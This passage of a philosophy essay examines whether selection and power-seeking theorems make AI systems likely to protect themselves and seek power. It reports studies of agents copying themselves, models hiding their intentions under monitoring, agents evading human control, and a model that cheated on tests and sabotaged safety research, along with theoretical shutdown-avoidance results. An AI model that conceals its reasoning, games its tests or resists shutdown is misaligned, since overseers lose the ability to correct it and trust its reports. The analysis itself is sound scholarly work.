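*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but denies that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also meets them, and breeders often keep aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that it will occur, but predicts its results using a narrower sense, which excludes selection by a purposeful selector. In their view, an AI system stays domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and goes feral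 if it starts to copy itself without supervision.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition necessarily makes technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators punished poor safety. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and is less transparent, but they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

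Hendrycks anticipated part of this. He argues that a developer who breeds out selfish traits may end up with less competitive systems, and that others can still build the selfish ones. He adds that people may come to depend on a system before they discover what is wrong with it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides selfish motives from its selectors must already have them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

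The domestication argument is persuasive for traits that selectors can see and dislike, but weaker for products that are hard to replace, because sellers may want them to be. Suppose two equally useful assistants start with the same number of customers and gain no new ones. One keeps 70% of its customers each year, and the other keeps 90% because it is harder to leave. After five years, the second has 78% of the remaining customers. This is selection for persistence under full human control, and it favours resistance to removal. But the resistance may lie in contracts and file formats, so the AI system need not have any motive to survive.

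### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Experiments have produced parts of the process that Hendrycks describes. In late 2024, Xudong Pan and co-authors reported that agents built on two openly available language models had made separate running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had asked for the copies and supplied the tools, and the copies did not compete. In 2025, Bowen Baker and co-authors found that when training strongly penalized misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept misbehaving. This supports Hendrycks's warning that selecting against a trait may favour concealing it, though here the concealment arose because training selected for a high score.

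Lo and Zhao add the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. AI systems evaded human control in that incident, but nobody has shown that the agents descended from systems that had spread by evading it. Convincing evidence for Hendrycks's argument would be a study of several generations of deployed systems which found that, among equally useful systems, those harder to shut down had more successors.

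Biologists are debating how close such evolution might be. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how near it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry treats instrumental convergence as a separate question. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he says the argument for it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

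In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. One candidate is the share of a system's copies that are made without a human decision. Another is how much longer a system that is hard to remove stays in use than an equally useful one that is easy to remove.

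## Whether shared selection makes agreement count as evidence

Biologists, economists and students of politics all model agents that protect themselves and gather resources. If selection explains this agreement, it might tell us something about advanced AI systems as well. The argument has four steps:

1. Selection acts on organisms, firms and states.
2. It makes optimizing models approximately true of them.
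3. The agreement between the models therefore reflects the world, and not only their shared mathematics.
4. It therefore supports instrumental convergence for AI systems.

The evidence for the first two steps is strongest for particular traits of organisms, such as the sex ratios of fig wasps, and weakest for states. Even if both steps were well established, steps 3 and 4 could fail, because they depend on when agreement counts as evidence.

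### One cause, or several of the same kind

If both lamps in a room go out at once, we suspect a blown fuse rather than two burnt-out bulbs. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used this example, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, to introduce the principle, published in 1956, that two events have a common cause if they occur together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other. The events are independent once we take that cause into account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains.

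Suppose that in any hour the fuse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of blowing, and each bulb has the same chance of burning out. Each lamp then goes out in about two hours out of a thousand. If the lamps failed independently, both would go out in the same hour about four times in a million hours. Because they share a fuse, both go out about a thousand times in a million hours. Among the hours when the fuse stays intact, both go out in one hour out of a million, as we would expect of two unconnected bulbs.

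Selection separately led fig wasps to lay more daughters, closed inefficient bakeries and ended Hanover's existence as a state. Unlike in the fuse example, no single event caused all three outcomes, but the selection argument requires only that the same kind of process acted in each case.

Similar effects can easily have separate causes. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, Sober (2001) argued that two quantities will be correlated if both keep rising, even if they have nothing to do with each other. His example is the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain. If both rise steadily for eight years, both will be above average in the last four. High seas and expensive bread then coincide in half of the years, compared with a quarter if the two varied independently. San Pedro, reassessing the example, quotes Sober as saying that we feel no need to look for a common cause,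 because each quantity rises for its own reasons.

Sober also drew on the concepts of homology and homoplasy from evolutionary biology. Homology is similarity that species inherit from a common ancestor, as with the arm bones of bats and humans. Homoplasy is similarity that species evolve separately, as with the wings of bats and birds. A modelling artefact corresponds to homology because the models inherited their mathematics from a common source, so it has a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. The selection explanation corresponds to homoplasy because similar pressures separately produce similar behaviour.

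Separate causes require separate evidence. Showing that selection shaped wasp broods explains nothing about armies, whereas finding one blown fuse explains why two lamps went out. But separate causes are better for consilience, because three fields would provide little more evidence than one if a single event had produced all their agreement.

### Models that share an assumption

The usual method of judging agreement between models is robustness analysis, which the population biologist Richard Levins defended in 1966. Every model contains simplifications that its makers know to be false, so a result may come from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share one biological assumption. If they all give the same result, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt, a philosopher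 of biology, argued more generally that a conclusion is more credible if several independent routes lead to it.

The standard example is a model of predators and their prey. Prey multiply at rate $r$, each predator catches them at rate $a$, a fraction $b$ of the catch becomes new predators, and predators die at rate $m$. The populations are in balance when there are $m/(ab)$ prey and $r/a$ predators. With $r=0.5$, $m=0.3$, $a=0.01$ and $b=0.1$, this gives 300 prey and 50 predators. A pesticide that kills both species might lower $r$ to 0.4 and raise $m$ to 0.4. The balance then shifts to 400 prey and 40 predators, so spraying a crop pest can increase its numbers. Ecologists get the same result from models with random fluctuations and with other formulas for how predators catch prey, so it evidently doesn't depend on those details. It does depend on the assumption, shared by all these models,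 that predators reduce the number of prey and prey increase the number of predators.

Orzack and Sober criticized robustness analysis in 1993. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), which defends a version of the method, they called it a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. Comparing models yields no new observations, and models that share a false assumption can all agree on a false result. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's *Buyer beware* (2011) concludes that robustness analysis is best regarded as "a method of discovery rather than confirmation".

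Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between instruments. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, that person probably does, because faulty scales are unlikely to err by the same amount. The person's weight causes the readings, but facts about predators don't cause the equations in a predation model to have a particular solution. Models that share an assumption are also not independent. Learning that one yields a result makes us expect the next to yield it too, even if we already knew that the result was true. Instruments can have a similar problem, since all the scales will show the same wrong weight if the person is wearing a heavy rucksack.

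Defenders of the method have conceded part of this. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts Harris's point that models which agree in this way violate the independence condition its defenders had proposed. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, had already limited their claims for it. The method can show that a result doesn't depend on particular false simplifications, which makes the inference from the core assumptions more reliable. But it should not make anyone believe the result without empirical support for those assumptions.

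The core assumption in optimizing models of organisms, firms and states is that the agent maximizes something. Agreement among these models therefore supports only the conditional claim that anything that maximizes, and has a future and a budget, will tend to protect itself and gather resources. It can't show that birds, banks or governments actually maximize anything. Both sides of the dispute about robustness should accept this. So Step 3 depends on comparing models with observed behaviour in each field, and adding more fields that use the same model does not help.

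### Where competition leaves little choice

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn proposed a reason why optimizing models fit some agents better than others. Rational choice theory usually explains an action by the agent's beliefs and preferences. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they argued that it often works better as a theory of the agent's surroundings. They thought it "most credible under conditions of scarcity", where people's choices are severely constrained. A firm in a competitive market must behave roughly as if it maximized profit, whatever its managers want. For similar reasons, political parties are much easier to predict than individual voters.

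Another of their examples is James Scott's work on peasants close to starvation, who minimize risk. Suppose a family needs 100 sacks of grain a year and can't store any. One crop always yields 110 sacks. Another yields 160 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, with equal probability, for an average of 120. The family can't survive a bad year with the second crop. Without knowing anything else about its preferences, we can predict that it will plant the first, whereas a rich landowner might plant either.

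The prediction would hold even if families chose without thinking. Only about 3% of those who always planted the risky crop would last five years, so nearly all long-established families would grow the safe one. Selection and foresight lead to the same behaviour here. A close fit under harsh constraints is therefore evidence that the surroundings matter, but not that selection alone produced the behaviour. Such a fit is still a problem for the artefact explanation, because theorists use the same mathematics for voters as for parties.

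Selection might also matter before it has acted. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000) distinguishes explaining how a pattern of behaviour arose from explaining why it is resilient. A government could be prudent out of habit, but it would still lose out to rivals if it became reckless. This would help with step 1, because selection could then explain why prudent behaviour is stable even if few states die. But it calls for evidence about what happens to those who depart from the pattern. Competition does not seem to have corrected the American retail chains' uniform prices, for example.

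Protevi's notes also contain a warning against using highly constrained cases to build a general theory of human psychology. The warning applies to AI too, because Bostrom's clearest case is a superintelligence without rivals, whose choices would be less constrained than those of any firm. If optimizing models succeed because competition leaves firms little choice, their success is weak evidence about an agent with no competitors. In a later paper, Ferejohn and Satz allowed that the assumption of a single mechanism behind action in every context may hold "only locally", for certain classes of choice.

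### How much three agreeing fields are worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared source can weaken the evidence. Take the claim that selected agents tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Suppose each of three fields has an 80% chance of reporting this if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the fields are independent, the chance that all three report it is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ if the claim is true and $0.4^3 = 0.064$ if it is false. Their agreement therefore favours the claim by 8 to 1, and someone who began 50% confident should now be 89% confident.

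Now suppose there is a chance $q$ that all three fields merely share a template, which makes them agree 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. The agreement then favours the claim by

$$\frac{0.9q + 0.512(1-q)}{0.9q + 0.064(1-q)} \text{ to } 1.$$

| Chance of a shared template | Support from the agreement | Confidence of someone who began undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 to 1 | 89% |
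| 10% | 3.7 to 1 | 79% |
| 25% | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

If the chance of a template is 50%, most of the support disappears, and adding more fields would not restore it. If ten fields agreed, and the template still had a 90% chance of making them all agree, the support would fall to about 1.1 to 1, because ten independent fields would rarely all agree even about something true. Their agreement would mainly suggest that they had copied from one another. Even with three fields, agreement raises the probability of a template from 50% to about 76%.

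The best way to lower that probability is to find observations that a template does not predict. One such observation, which the strength-of-selection test can reveal, is a closer fit where selection is stronger. Suppose this pattern is three times as likely without a template as with one. Finding it once would reduce an even chance of a template to 25%, and a second, independent finding would reduce it to 10%. The agreement would then favour the claim by 3.7 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

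One finding of this kind comes from fig wasps and a weaker one comes from Texas electricity firms, though both have other possible explanations. The historical studies of European states can't yet provide a third.

The same method also correctly predicts the opposite of self-preservation in fig wasp mothers, whose fitness hardly depends on their own survival. This counts against the idea that the method is a template that always produces self-preservation. But the wasps are also an exception to the claim itself, so the agreement is more trustworthy but does not cover every case.

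Alchian, Waltz and Omohundro did not arrive at their arguments independently of other fields, which makes a shared template more likely. A shared model can still be correct in every field, but these connections make it unreasonable to count the three fields as independent evidence.

### From selected systems to possible agents

Even if better evidence established step 3, step 4 would still require an inference from agents shaped by selection to AI systems, which may have a different origin. To see the problem, imagine 1,000 possible agent designs, of which 100 protect themselves. Selection for persistence keeps 90% of those and 10% of the rest, which leaves 90 of each kind. Half of the survivors protect themselves, although only a tenth of the original designs did.

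Studying only the survivors would show what the filter favours, not what agents in general are like. If a different filter kept designs for their scores on programming tests, and self-protection made no difference to those scores, a tenth of the survivors would protect themselves. Agreement due to selection therefore supports a narrower claim than Bostrom's. It gives us reason to expect self-protection in AI systems selected for persistence, but little reason to expect it in those that training has selected only for score.

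The narrower claim also leaves open how much power such systems would seek. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, using nation-states as an analogy for AI, point out that a state can seek power without wiping out all its competitors. It may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. An AI system could likewise want some power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it.

### The power-seeking theorems

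A mathematical argument might support instrumental convergence for every possible agent even if selection can't. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors tried to prove a version of it without assuming anything about evolution or competition. They defined power roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and asked how often an agent that maximizes its reward would keep its options open.

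Suppose a machine can switch off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose one of three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward requires staying on. An optimal agent therefore avoids switching off in three quarters of the cases. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, the share would be 99%. Mathematicians call the set of reorderings an orbit, and the theorem uses orbits to state what "most" reward functions favour.

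But developers choose rewards deliberately, not at random. If they reward a machine for switching off on request, they choose one of the 6 orders in which switching off is best. The theorem counts possible goals but does not measure how likely training is to produce each one. It also applies to optimal agents, and trained systems are often not optimal. Turner himself argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained system's goal. Critics noted further restrictions on the original theorems, which generally do not cover environments that involve chance.

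Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to non-optimal decision-makers whose behaviour can be redirected by changing a parameter. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof takes training into account, but the result still depends on which of these goals the agent learns.

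Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and having more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

Such biases can be small. Suppose an agent has three options, two with certain outcomes and one that is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the value of each outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option 29% of the time, compared with 33% without bias. The bias arises because the average of two values is seldom very high. If one path leads to eleven outcomes and another to ten different ones, the best outcome lies on the first path only 52% of the time. The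 bias in the shutdown example was large because it compared many outcomes with one.

Even the bias towards preserving goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal can no longer fail at it. This is compatible with Gallow's result, since an agent could tend to protect its goals without being irrational when it changes them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions a more basic part of the argument. It points out that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support his conclusion about danger.

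The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the leading theorems face five challenges. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Some means, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

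Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the usefulness of power doesn't establish that an agent will pursue it, let alone regardless of the consequences. Selection could support the claim that an agent will pursue power, since it can produce agents that gather resources without calculating why. It gives much less support to the claim that an agent will do so regardless of the consequences, since Sweden gave up competing with the great powers and survived.

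Thorstad's case against expecting extreme goals is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can recognize a badly specified goal, but weak evidence of how they will act, because the question was hypothetical. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research, even though it was trained on the same kind of human writing that teaches models about morality.

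*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. It agrees that an agent's options often have no clear ranking by power, so a tendency to seek power may not help predict what the agent does. For example, one option might bring money and another allies, and which is better depends on the agent's goal. The prediction becomes more useful if an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would give it almost everything the other options offer. Firms and states rarely get such a chance, so their behaviour provides little evidence about an AI system that has one.
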